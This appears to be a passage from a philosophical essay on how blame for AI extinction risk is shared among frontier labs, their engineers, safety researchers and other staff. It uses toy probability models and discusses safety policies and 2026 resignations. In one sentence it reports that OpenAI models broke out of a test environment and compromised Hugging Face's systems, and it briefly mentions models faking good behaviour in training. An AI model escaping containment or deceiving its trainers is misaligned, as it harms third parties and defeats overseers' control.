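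No AI system has caused such a catastrophe. If one did, these companies, unlike the pilot with the locked controls, could not plead ignorance. They would more likely say that their rivals were building the same thing, so holding back would have changed very little. Thompson rejects that excuse when officials use it, but the companies have a stronger version.

### The case for taking part

The stronger version adds that a careful company can make disaster less likely by joining the race. Anthropic makes this argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The policy's previous version committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. It now argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong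 safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation hasn't arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI likewise argued in November 2026 that a lab holding back on its own can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

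The argument from marginal risk can be a good defence. If a sober passenger takes the wheel of a speeding bus from a drunk driver and then crashes on an icy bend, we don't say he should have stayed in his seat. But his defence holds only if he was the better driver and there was no way to stop the bus.

Häggström lists four likely reasons why the companies keep going: the argument that "someone else will", the belief that it matters who gets there first, confidence that one's own company can handle the danger, and commercial incentives. Häggström thinks all four help explain the race but warns that an explanation isn't automatically an excuse. Acting on "someone else will" and on commercial incentives resembles always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by being selfish but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

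### How much one company adds

Between three and ten companies are developing AI at the frontier, depending on how one counts, so a natural first estimate is that each accounts for between a tenth and a third of the total risk. If the total risk of human extinction were 20%, each company's share would be between 2% and 7%, which few people would call acceptable.

The estimate is about right when the risks are small and independent. If each of three developers independently has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is 2.97%. If one developer withdraws, it falls to 1.99%, a drop of about a third. The estimate becomes inaccurate when the risks are large, because they overlap.

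In a simple model, three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building a system capable of killing everyone, and all three are equally likely to do so first. Each has only a 10% chance of having *aligned* its system by then, meaning made it safe enough not to kill everyone. The first such system determines the outcome, because if it is aligned, it prevents later ones from doing harm. The chance that at least one developer builds such a system is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, and the chance of disaster is nine-tenths of that, or about 89%.

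| Developers still building | Chance of disaster | Added by the last to join |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

If one company withdraws and the other two carry on, the risk falls by only 2.9 percentage points, about a tenth of an equal share of the risk (29.8 points). The reductions each company could make by withdrawing alone add up to less than 9 points, so more than 80 points of risk are missing from all three companies' calculations, even though all of the risk would vanish if they stopped together. The fishermen's blame followed almost the same pattern.

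The more reckless competitors there are, the less difference each company makes. With ten such developers, one company's withdrawal would lower the risk by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. A company could then truthfully say that it was adding almost nothing to a 90% chance of human extinction.

The figure of 2.9 points also depends on assumptions that could make it too high or too low. The developers use similar technology, so they may well succeed or fail together. If there is an 80% chance that all of them can build such a system and a 20% chance that none can, the risk is 72% whether one company is building or three, and one company's withdrawal does not reduce it. On the other hand, the figure is based on the assumption that a company's departure has no effect on its rivals. A leading developer attracts investment and shows others what is possible, and competition with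 it may make them hurry. If its withdrawal lowered each rival's chance of success from 80% to 70%, the risk would fall to 81.9%, a difference of 7.4 points.

### What the measures of blame make of 2.9 points

The table applies the earlier measures to one company in the model, leaving out costs.

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Graded view, if it expects both rivals to carry on | 0.029 |
| Beckers's measure, with α at 0.1 | 0.059 |
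| Shapley share of the group's blame | 0.298 |
| Graded view, if it expects both rivals to stop | 0.72 |

On the graded view, each company can lower its score from 0.72 to 0.029 by expecting the worst of the other two. Beckers's measure roughly doubles the lower figure because it also counts the 30% chance that the company's own system is the one that kills everybody. The three companies as a group score 0.89, and the Shapley value assigns each a third of that, regardless of what it expects its rivals to do. If Zimmerman is right that blame isn't a fixed amount to be divided up, a third may be too little for each company.

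A score of 0.029 means 2.9 percentage points of extinction risk, or roughly 230 million expected deaths among the about eight billion people alive. The resident in version A, who stayed in bed and gave up 20 expected lives, seemed considerably to blame. Whether her blame counted as slight depended on how we combined the odds with the number of deaths, but that choice hardly matters here, because the blame is large either way. Suppose again that blame grows as the cube root of the number of deaths, so that killing eight billion people is 2,000 times as blameworthy as killing one. Taking 2.9% of that gives 58 times the blame for one death, and taking the cube root of 230 million expected deaths gives about 613 times.

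The size of the sacrifice doesn't do much to excuse the companies either. Withdrawing would cost investors a fortune, but at $10 million a life, the figure used for the residents, 230 million expected deaths come to $2,300 trillion, more than a thousand times the valuation in Anthropic's prospectus.

These figures depend on the model's probabilities, which nobody should treat as forecasts. A company might think the true risk is far smaller, but even if its withdrawal lowered the risk by only one in a million, that would still prevent 8,000 deaths in expectation. Häggström makes the same calculation for a single model release and calls the result "an awful lot of corpses", but he is reluctant to condemn the release on that ground alone because of the problems with fanaticism. That caution does not apply to a risk of 2.9 percentage points, or to the 10 to 25 percent that Amodei gave for the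 danger as a whole.

On a quality-of-will account, the best question to ask about a company is what it would do if its choice mattered more, which is also a question that separated Nora from Ruth. A developer that would go ahead even if it were the only one in the race and would add 72 points of risk can't say that it went ahead because its contribution was small.

### Adding to a danger

The residents at the dam failed to reduce a danger they hadn't created. AI developers are more like three firms tunnelling for gold underneath the dam. One firm points out that even if it stops digging, the dam will almost certainly collapse because the other two will continue. This argument from marginal risk makes stopping look like a rescue attempt with poor odds, when the firm would only be ceasing to endanger the residents itself.

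Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula treats adding a risk the same as declining to remove one, but most people think the difference matters. We may leave a stranger in a small danger if helping her would be a great nuisance, but we may not put her in the same danger to spare ourselves an equal nuisance. On that view, a company that adds 2.9 points of risk is more to blame than a bystander who declines to remove 2.9 points.

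The excuse would also sound odd in most other dangerous trades. A laboratory might handle viruses so carelessly that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. If its director learned that a second laboratory was just as careless, the director still wouldn't be permitted to carry on, and the first laboratory would still cause a large part of the danger. One such laboratory has an 11% chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and two have a 21% chance between them. The risks overlap much more in the three-developer model, where disaster is likely anyway, but it would be strange if the laboratory's conduct became more excusable as more laboratories copied it.

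A company can also make its marginal risk look small by moving in small steps. Each new model may be only slightly more dangerous than the one a rival released last month, and the rival can say the same about its next model. If ten companies each add one percentage point of risk a month, the total grows by up to ten points a month, though no company adds more than one. Häggström makes a related point about the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who has said that he would accept a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for continued AI development. If that limit were applied separately to every release by every company, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. The resident who wanted to skip each second of her night's work because it added so little made the same mistake, and to avoid it here we have to judge a company's whole programme of development rather than each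 release.

### When taking part would make people safer

None of this defeats the example of the sober passenger on the bus. A company that lowers the total risk by taking part adds a danger of its own, but people are better off because it joined. Suppose that in the model one company has a 30% chance of having aligned its system, while its two rivals still have a 10% chance each. The chance of disaster is 82.7% if all three build and 86.4% if the careful company stays out, so its participation saves about 300 million expected lives. Its score on the graded view is therefore zero, even though there is a 23% chance that its own system kills everybody.

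In the model, the third company must have about a 19% chance of success with alignment to avoid raising the risk of disaster, nearly twice the 10% chance of each of its rivals. At 15% it would still make disaster more likely, because its presence also makes it more likely that somebody builds a deadly system at all. Even if all three companies had a 30% chance, the third would add 2.2 percentage points to the risk.

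So the defence works only for a company that is much more careful than the others, and the history of the industry suggests that founders easily believe this of their own company. According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders set out to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, OpenAI grew out of similar ideals and distrust of DeepMind, and Anthropic and xAI then each grew out of distrust of OpenAI. Some of these founders may have been right about the company they distrusted. But they can't all be much more careful than average, and each had money and fame to gain from thinking they were. Their optimism about themselves is self-serving, as the resident's pessimism about the dam was, and should be judged in the same way, by what a reasonable person with the same evidence would have believed.

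Even a company that really is more careful may do harm by joining. If competition from it led its rivals to cut corners, and their chance of alignment fell from 10% to 4%, the benefit of its own 30% chance would disappear. A company that relies on this defence therefore has to consider how its presence affects its rivals, not just whether it is the most careful of the three.

### Safety frameworks that depend on competitors

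Some companies have written the argument into their rules. Anthropic defines a *marginal risk analysis* as arguing that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But the risks from rivals' systems are unavoidable only for a company acting alone. The companies could avert them together, and each company's own systems contribute to the risks that the others would call unavoidable.

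The policy does limit the use of such reasoning. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on a marginal risk analysis to justify going ahead, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the analysis plays a major role, the risk report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, in addition to the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic also promises to admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small.

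Anthropic expects to maintain some safeguards whatever other companies do, such as its existing protections against people using its models to make biological weapons. It recommends stricter safeguards for the whole industry but won't promise to adopt them alone. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else with a highly capable model, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards. In either case, it will delay development if necessary.

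This is a respectable answer to the question for Nora and Ruth, because Anthropic promises to be more careful when its choice matters more. The second promise also resembles the position of the 28 residents who would have gone to the dam if enough others had. But the two promises leave a large gap, because neither applies when the race is close and a single competitor is careless, which is the situation in the three-developer model. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

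OpenAI's rules contain a more direct clause. When it published version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

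So a company may relax a safeguard because a competitor lacks it. The third of OpenAI's conditions is less strict than it sounds because it is a test of marginal risk, and such tests get easier to pass as the rest of the industry becomes less safe. If a rival has already released a system that helps terrorists, a second such system may not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must still stay more protective than its rival, but it could meet that requirement by being only slightly more protective.

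Putting these conditions in writing has some merit. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI judges that honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company won't keep in practice, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. If they do, Anthropic's prediction about its competitors will have helped to make itself true, like the fishermen's.

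### Whether the companies could agree

The passenger's other defence was that nobody could have stopped the bus. Friedenberg and Halpern's measure accounts for this through coordination cost, and it doesn't require a plan that is sure to work. Suppose an agreement to stop among the three companies in the model had only a 30% chance of holding. Leaving out costs, their score as a group would be about 0.27, and each company's share would be 0.09, still three times its score on the graded view.

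A company can also keep building while making a serious public offer to stop when the others do. If the offer has a 5% chance of leading all three companies to stop, it lowers the risk by about 4.5 points, compared with 2.9 points if the company quits alone. In the model, an offer lowers the risk more than quitting alone if its chance of success is above about 3%. A company that says withdrawal is pointless has therefore given a reason to work hard for an agreement, and its blame depends heavily on whether it does.

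In one respect, coordination should be much easier for AI companies than for fifty neighbours in the middle of the night. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia met at the White House and signed the Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). This shows that the companies can meet and agree on a text, but much less about whether they can agree to hold back. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is one page long and voluntary. It asks each company for four kinds of checks, including outside evaluation and supervision by an independent board, and refers vaguely to future laws. Basu sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

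Since then, the two best-known rivals have asked for limits. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits on AI development in late November, with a shared measure of progress based on how well a model predicts text. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei called for a "speed limit" on the same day.

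They have also paused on their own. OpenAI put off its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, after its models broke out of a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Landymore adds that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These pauses are short, and a company may be able to pause for six weeks but not for two years. Still, they are evidence against the claim that competition leaves a developer no choice.

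A company gives up little by asking for a limit that nobody has yet defined. OpenAI's proposal leaves open where the first threshold lies and how a company would pass it. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will soon discover how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, explains why a worldwide ban on more capable AI would be difficult. People would first have to agree that the technology threatens humanity's survival. Many who agreed would still have powerful incentives to keep building it, and because they are in a race, none of them can end it by stopping alone. The line between permitted and forbidden systems would also be fuzzy.

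These are good reasons to expect negotiations to be slow, but they don't all excuse the companies. Disagreement about the danger is no obstacle between companies that have both announced it. Friedenberg and Halpern's measure of coordination costs ignores unwillingness, so wanting to win doesn't count as one. Being unable to check what rivals are doing is a real coordination cost, because a company that stopped in good faith might leave AI development to a rival that cheated. Cappelen and colleagues are also considering a ban that would have to last for thousands of years. A pause of a year or two, while researchers worked on alignment, would require much less of everyone. Governments could make a pause easier to enforce, and in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks them to change developers' incentives and help with monitoring.

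An American agreement would leave out Chinese developers. Häggström thinks people who raise this objection tend to forget that China's leaders are probably no keener than America's to destroy the world. The two governments have agreed on a narrow limit before. They held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side probably had to give up anything it wanted for that agreement, but both would have to give something up to limit how capable AI systems may become.

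When American companies speak of rivals who won't stop, they often have China in mind, but an agreement among the American companies could still reduce the risk. Suppose we add a fourth developer to the model, outside any agreement, with a 30% chance of building a deadly system and the same 10% chance of aligning it. If all four build, the chance of disaster is 89.5%. If the other three stop together, it falls by more than 62 points, to 27%. If only one of them withdrew, it would fall by just 2 points, so each has an even better excuse for not withdrawing alone than it had without the fourth developer.

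## Individual researchers and engineers at AI companies

In the three-developer model, a company that drops out lowers the risk of disaster by 2.9 percentage points. An engineer who leaves that company changes the risk far less, because it has thousands of other employees and can hire a replacement. So if the graded view excuses anyone who works on AI, it should excuse her.

A researcher at an AI company would find it hard to plead ignorance of the risk. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the risk at more than 10% within the next decade and said the company didn't yet have a plan for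 aligning superintelligence. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) vouches for the sincerity of Hubinger, a former manager of Benton's who has worked on these problems for almost a decade.

Employees who share this fear do very different jobs. Suppose Mira makes a company's models more capable and Sofia works on alignment there. Owen's job gives him little influence over either, but he could object or resign.

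### An engineer who makes the systems more capable

Mira is one of 2,000 engineers at her company, which is one of the three in the model. If each engineer accounts for an equal share of the 2.9 points and nobody would replace her, her leaving would prevent about 115,000 expected deaths. If the company would replace her with someone 95% as productive, her leaving would prevent a twentieth of that, or about 5,800, and her score on the graded view would be about 0.0000007.

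Dividing the company's effect equally is crude, because one engineer mostly affects when a dangerous system arrives, not whether it does. Suppose instead that each year of delay would lower the risk by one percentage point because researchers would have more time to work on alignment. If Mira's work brings the system forward by an hour, she adds about one in a million to the risk, or about 9,000 expected deaths. Both estimates rest on invented numbers and could easily be a hundred times too high, but even then they would exceed fifty expected deaths.

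Mira can reply that AI will also save lives. About 7,000 people die every hour, and if advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, getting it an hour sooner would save about 700 people. That is much less than 9,000, but it would be the larger number if a year's delay lowered the risk by less than about 0.08 percentage points. Her defence depends on how much safer a delay would make us, and on whether we count only people alive today, since extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing.

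Mira's blame depends heavily on whether we take a fraction of the blame for killing everyone or calculate blame from expected deaths, a choice that hardly mattered for the companies. If blame again grows as the cube root of the number of deaths, the first method gives her about 1/700 of the blame for one death, and the second gives her about 18 times the blame for one death. As with the residents, the second method seems the better guide, but only if she understood what was at stake.

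Coxon, whose job was like Mira's, spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, according to Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* (2026). In an interview carried by The Bhutanese, he describes colleagues who have accepted that the race is happening and think the best they can do is concentrate on making their own work as safe as possible. In his resignation post, quoted by CTech, he asks other researchers whether they should do that "because ‘it's happening anyway’".

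As with Nora and Ruth, we can ask whether Mira would stop if her stopping would end the project. If she would, her small effect may be her reason for staying at work. If she would carry on because the work is fascinating and well paid, her small effect is not her reason and doesn't excuse her. She might also believe that building capable systems at a careful company lowers the overall risk. Some engineers believe this while admitting that they may be badly wrong. If Mira has tested that belief against the arguments of people who reject it, she may care enough and still be doing harm. But she has the same motive to deceive herself as the companies' founders.

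On Kutz's complicity principle, Mira's tiny effect is no defence, because she intentionally does her part in building the system. Nobody at the company plans a catastrophe, but its leaders have warned that the project could cause one, so she can't treat it as a surprise, as the robber's arson was. On Collins and de Haan's account, she is also closely connected to her colleagues, because she knows what the company is building and helps to decide how. That seems enough to bring some of the disaster within the scope of her blame, even if leaving would have done little to prevent it.

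Other developers offer other excuses. Griffin, Green and Welie (2025), in *Excuses, excuses*, compare what AI developers told earlier researchers with the excuses that Thompson found in large organisations. Devdiscourse's *‘Problem of many hands’ shields AI developers from blame* lists four of them, with the replies:

- Developers say they are responsible only for the uses they intended. But if they can foresee a misuse, they should design against it.
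- They say nobody can predict how people will use a system. But the people who choose and prepare its data are better placed than most to try.
- They say that they have to follow the company's orders. But they often have discretion over technical choices that affect people's safety.
- They say that the harm is inevitable. But expecting a harm is a reason to reduce it.

The last reply needs a qualification, because if a harm really were inevitable, nobody could reduce it, and Mira could not be blamed for failing to. But people who call a harm inevitable usually mean that somebody else will cause it if they don't, which is the excuse Thompson rejected.

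These studies deal mostly with harms such as bias and lost jobs. Griffin is impatient with talk of a robot apocalypse, and in Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects* she says that there is money behind it. She would leave legal responsibility with companies and their chief executives but expects developers to account for their own choices. She also observes that it suits companies to treat developers as "replaceable cogs". If Griffin is right, Mira's employer benefits when Mira thinks of herself as easy to replace, because people who think that way cause less trouble.

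### A safety researcher whose project will probably fail

Sofia's project has a 2% chance of preventing a disaster that would otherwise happen. This is a generous figure, chosen to match version A of the dam. If she works as well as anyone could and the project fails, she is no more to blame than the resident who worked through the night.

It is harder to say how much she would be to blame for giving up. In version A, fifty residents with independent 2% chances had a 64% chance that at least one would succeed, which would be encouraging if safety projects were also independent. Companies often rely on several imperfect safeguards, hoping that one will work when another fails. But Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that this helps only to the extent that the safeguards fail for different reasons. If ten safeguards each have an independent 10%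 chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as with one safeguard.

The table shows how this affects fifty safety projects like Sofia's. In the middle row, all fifty rely on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being true. If it is true, each project has an independent 20% chance of working. If it is false, they all fail.

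| How the projects are related | Chance that at least one works | Added by the fiftieth project |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 0.7 points |
| All rely on one assumption | 10% | 0.00004 points |
| All succeed or fail together | 2% | 0 |

Each project has a 2% chance of success in every row, so Sofia can't tell from her own odds how much she is contributing. In the middle row, if the assumption is true, one of the other 49 projects will almost certainly work, and if it is false, hers won't help.

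Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three techniques that fit easily into the usual way of training models share almost all of their weaknesses. One trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, another uses ratings from a second AI system, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three could fail if a model learned early in training to fake good behaviour, or if checking its work were nearly as hard as doing it. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and other researchers might fill in the table differently. Still, these projects look more like the middle row than the top one.

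Suppose Sofia could move to a project that has only a 1% chance of working but doesn't rely on the shared assumption. The move would raise the overall chance of success by about 0.9 percentage points, roughly 25,000 times as much as her present project does. On the graded view, she would therefore bear almost no blame for abandoning her present project to go surfing, but far more for conscientiously staying with it when she knew she could switch. This result is uncomfortable because the surfer seems to care less. But a quality-of-will account can miss that a researcher who cares about preventing a disaster has to care about which project would help. If Sofia stays where she is because the work is easier to publish, her devotion to it counts for less.

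Her work may also help the company build more dangerous systems. In the example of the gold miners under the dam, she would be the engineer who props up the tunnel. Her props make today's tunnel less likely to collapse but also let the firm dig further. Dung and Mai note that training on human ratings makes models more useful as well as better behaved, which is why companies do it anyway. If Sofia's work cut the risk from each model by a tenth but led the company to release twice as many, the total risk would rise by about 80%.

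The three approaches disagree about her. On the graded view, her blame depends on the net effect of her work, which may be tiny or even harmful. On a quality-of-will account, she usually deserves little blame. On Kutz's principle, she takes part in the same project as Mira, though it would be strange to hold the person installing the props as accountable as the person digging.

### An employee who could object or resign

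Owen works in the company's accounts department and thinks the company is risking everyone's lives. Suppose resigning publicly has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a law that lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. His score is then one in a hundred million. Yet with 8 billion people alive, resigning would save 80 lives in expectation. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $800 million, far more than he would lose by leaving.

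One can fairly ask what the one-in-a-million estimate is based on. The asteroid code had an exact chance of working, and the stranger's story about humming had no basis. Estimates for resignations fall in between, because there are a few cases to go on. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But Fortune (2026) counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety at the leading companies since 2023, and the earlier ones attracted less notice. Attention also doesn't necessarily lower the risk, and a change in policy is hard to trace to one person's resignation.

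A resignation can also make things worse. Benton writes that many safety researchers feel trapped because if they stop, less conscientious people will take over, and if they continue, they risk taking part in enormous harm. The risk from resigning is greater in some jobs than others. If Owen leaves the accounts department, a less worried accountant will do no damage. But a careless successor could do real harm in the job David Robinson left at OpenAI, where he led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026).

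Robinson explained his reasons in *The Atlantic* on October 3. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes passages in which he argues that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures are growing as its systems become more capable. OpenAI answered that it continues to improve its safety measures. If Robinson is right, another careful report would have done little about the problem, so his choice to leave and describe it in public is easier to defend than if the reports had been keeping the launches safe.

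Resigning can mean a large sacrifice. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, and Griffin says that whistleblowers often give up any future career in the field. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, Owen would be less to blame for staying if quitting required such a sacrifice, but he also has options that put less at risk. He could raise the matter with his manager, sign a letter or say publicly what he thinks. Hubinger agreed with Coxon in public and kept his job, and so did Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic. The writer Cal Newport found their replies more shocking than the resignation. The sacrifice involved in quitting is therefore a poor excuse for saying nothing.

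Owen can also act with others. Fortune reports that in July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. The letter shows how easily these employees can find one another, although it required little of the signatories themselves.

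Employees could go further by making a conditional pledge. Each would promise to stop work if half the technical staff at every frontier company made the same promise, and an outside body could keep the names secret until enough people had signed. The promise would take effect only if the strike were large, so nobody would lose a salary for a futile gesture. An employee who refused to sign couldn't use the poor odds of acting alone as an excuse. She might still have a good reason, such as expecting developers in other countries to take the lead, but she would have to defend it. The pledge would distinguish employees who would act if enough others did, like the residents who would have gone to the dam with enough company, from those who only say they would.

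If Owen objects but stays, Kutz's principle still applies to him, as it would to a lookout who tells the other robbers that he disapproves but keeps watch anyway. But as an accountant, Owen is much less closely connected to the dangerous part of the business than Mira is, so on Collins and de Haan's view the scope of his blame would be small. His objection matters more on a quality-of-will account, especially if he risked something by making it.

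### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published a letter to researchers at the frontier companies, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He argues that no company or country is ready to safely build the systems these companies are developing, and that safety work inside them isn't slowing the race enough because it can conflict with releasing the next model. He acknowledges "real reasons to continue", such as access to information and resources that outsiders lack, and doesn't set out to judge those who stay.

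Bengio also admits to playing down colleagues' warnings for years and believing whatever allowed the enjoyable work to continue. This optimism was convenient, as the resident's pessimism was. The letter is partly a recruiting appeal, since Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. Bengio therefore has an interest in the answer, as do the people who stay at AI companies and receive salaries and shares.

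The best case for staying is compatible with most of what Bengio says about the danger. A researcher can think that AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, that Anthropic has no adequate plan, and that no private company should be free to impose such a risk, and still decide to work there. Most importantly, her work can be good for the world even if her employer is bad for it. Companies at the frontier can study the newest models, publish evidence of dangerous behaviour and show regulators which safeguards are practical. A pause in development would only provide time, which somebody would have to use to learn how to make AI safe.

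This last step is acceptable on the graded view but not under Kutz's principle, and most people wouldn't accept it for every employer. If a chemist worked for a poisoner to make his poison slightly weaker, we would want to know whether she had tried to stop him. We would ask the same of safety researchers, and the answer often reflects well on them, since some press for regulation, warn the public and argue against releases.

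Staying at an AI company has dangers that are easy to underrate from inside. A researcher who owns shares loses money if her company slows down, and she spends her days with people who think the work is worthwhile. Her presence may reassure the public more than it should, and if most safety researchers gather at one company, they may all make the same mistakes. She can guard against some of this by keeping enough savings to leave, insisting on her freedom to publish her views, staying in touch with critics and deciding in advance what would make her resign. Whether she has done these things is better evidence of her motives than what she says about them.

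Dung and Mai's analysis suggests that the right place to work depends on the project. They think frontier companies are well placed to study debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, because the companies already have the equipment. Bengio and colleagues have proposed Scientist AI, systems that explain and predict without pursuing goals. Dung and Mai doubt that companies under competitive pressure will adopt it, because such systems would probably be less capable, but publicly funded groups could pursue it. Sofia would therefore waste her talents by leaving if her best project is debate, or by staying if it is Scientist AI.

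Benton is taking a third course by joining METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI companies' systems. Benton expects no political will to restrain AI while outsiders can't see what the companies are doing, and adds that companies that agreed to hold back together could face antitrust claims. An outside evaluator can help show the public what the companies are doing while keeping some access to their systems.

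Bengio's appeal addresses everybody at once, so we shouldn't judge it only by what one departure would do. If Sofia leaves alone, her company will probably replace her. If every safety researcher left together, the company would find it hard to present itself as careful, and governments might step in. The company might also carry on with nobody left to object. The most important question about Bengio's proposal is which of these would happen, and there has been no departure on that scale to learn from.

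### Condemning the people who stay

In online forums used by AI safety researchers and their critics, some people want to go further than Bengio and stigmatise anyone who works at a frontier AI company. They point out that most of us already look down on working for a tobacco company, and that tobacco kills about eight million people a year, while a misaligned superintelligence could kill eight billion. They add that nobody will believe a warning about extinction from people who stay friendly with those causing the danger.

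The comparison is based on the number of deaths and leaves out what the employees believe. Many engineers at AI companies think the danger is remote or that their own work reduces it, and their critics usually accuse them of negligence or wilful blindness, not of wanting anyone to die. Others reply that this is still a grave charge, because someone who seeks out a job with that much power over others takes on a duty most people never have, to think hard about whether their work might end the world. That seems right, and it applies with more force to staff who have said they believe the risk exceeds 10%. They can't defend themselves by saying they believe their work is harmless, and they need a good explanation of why they are doing it.

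We can call Mira's work indefensible without calling her evil, just as we can think that a kind neighbour did something terrible by staying in bed while the dam failed. Some employees who take part in these debates say that abuse makes them less willing to listen. This gives critics a reason to choose their words carefully if they want Mira to resign or speak up, but it doesn't reduce the blame she deserves.
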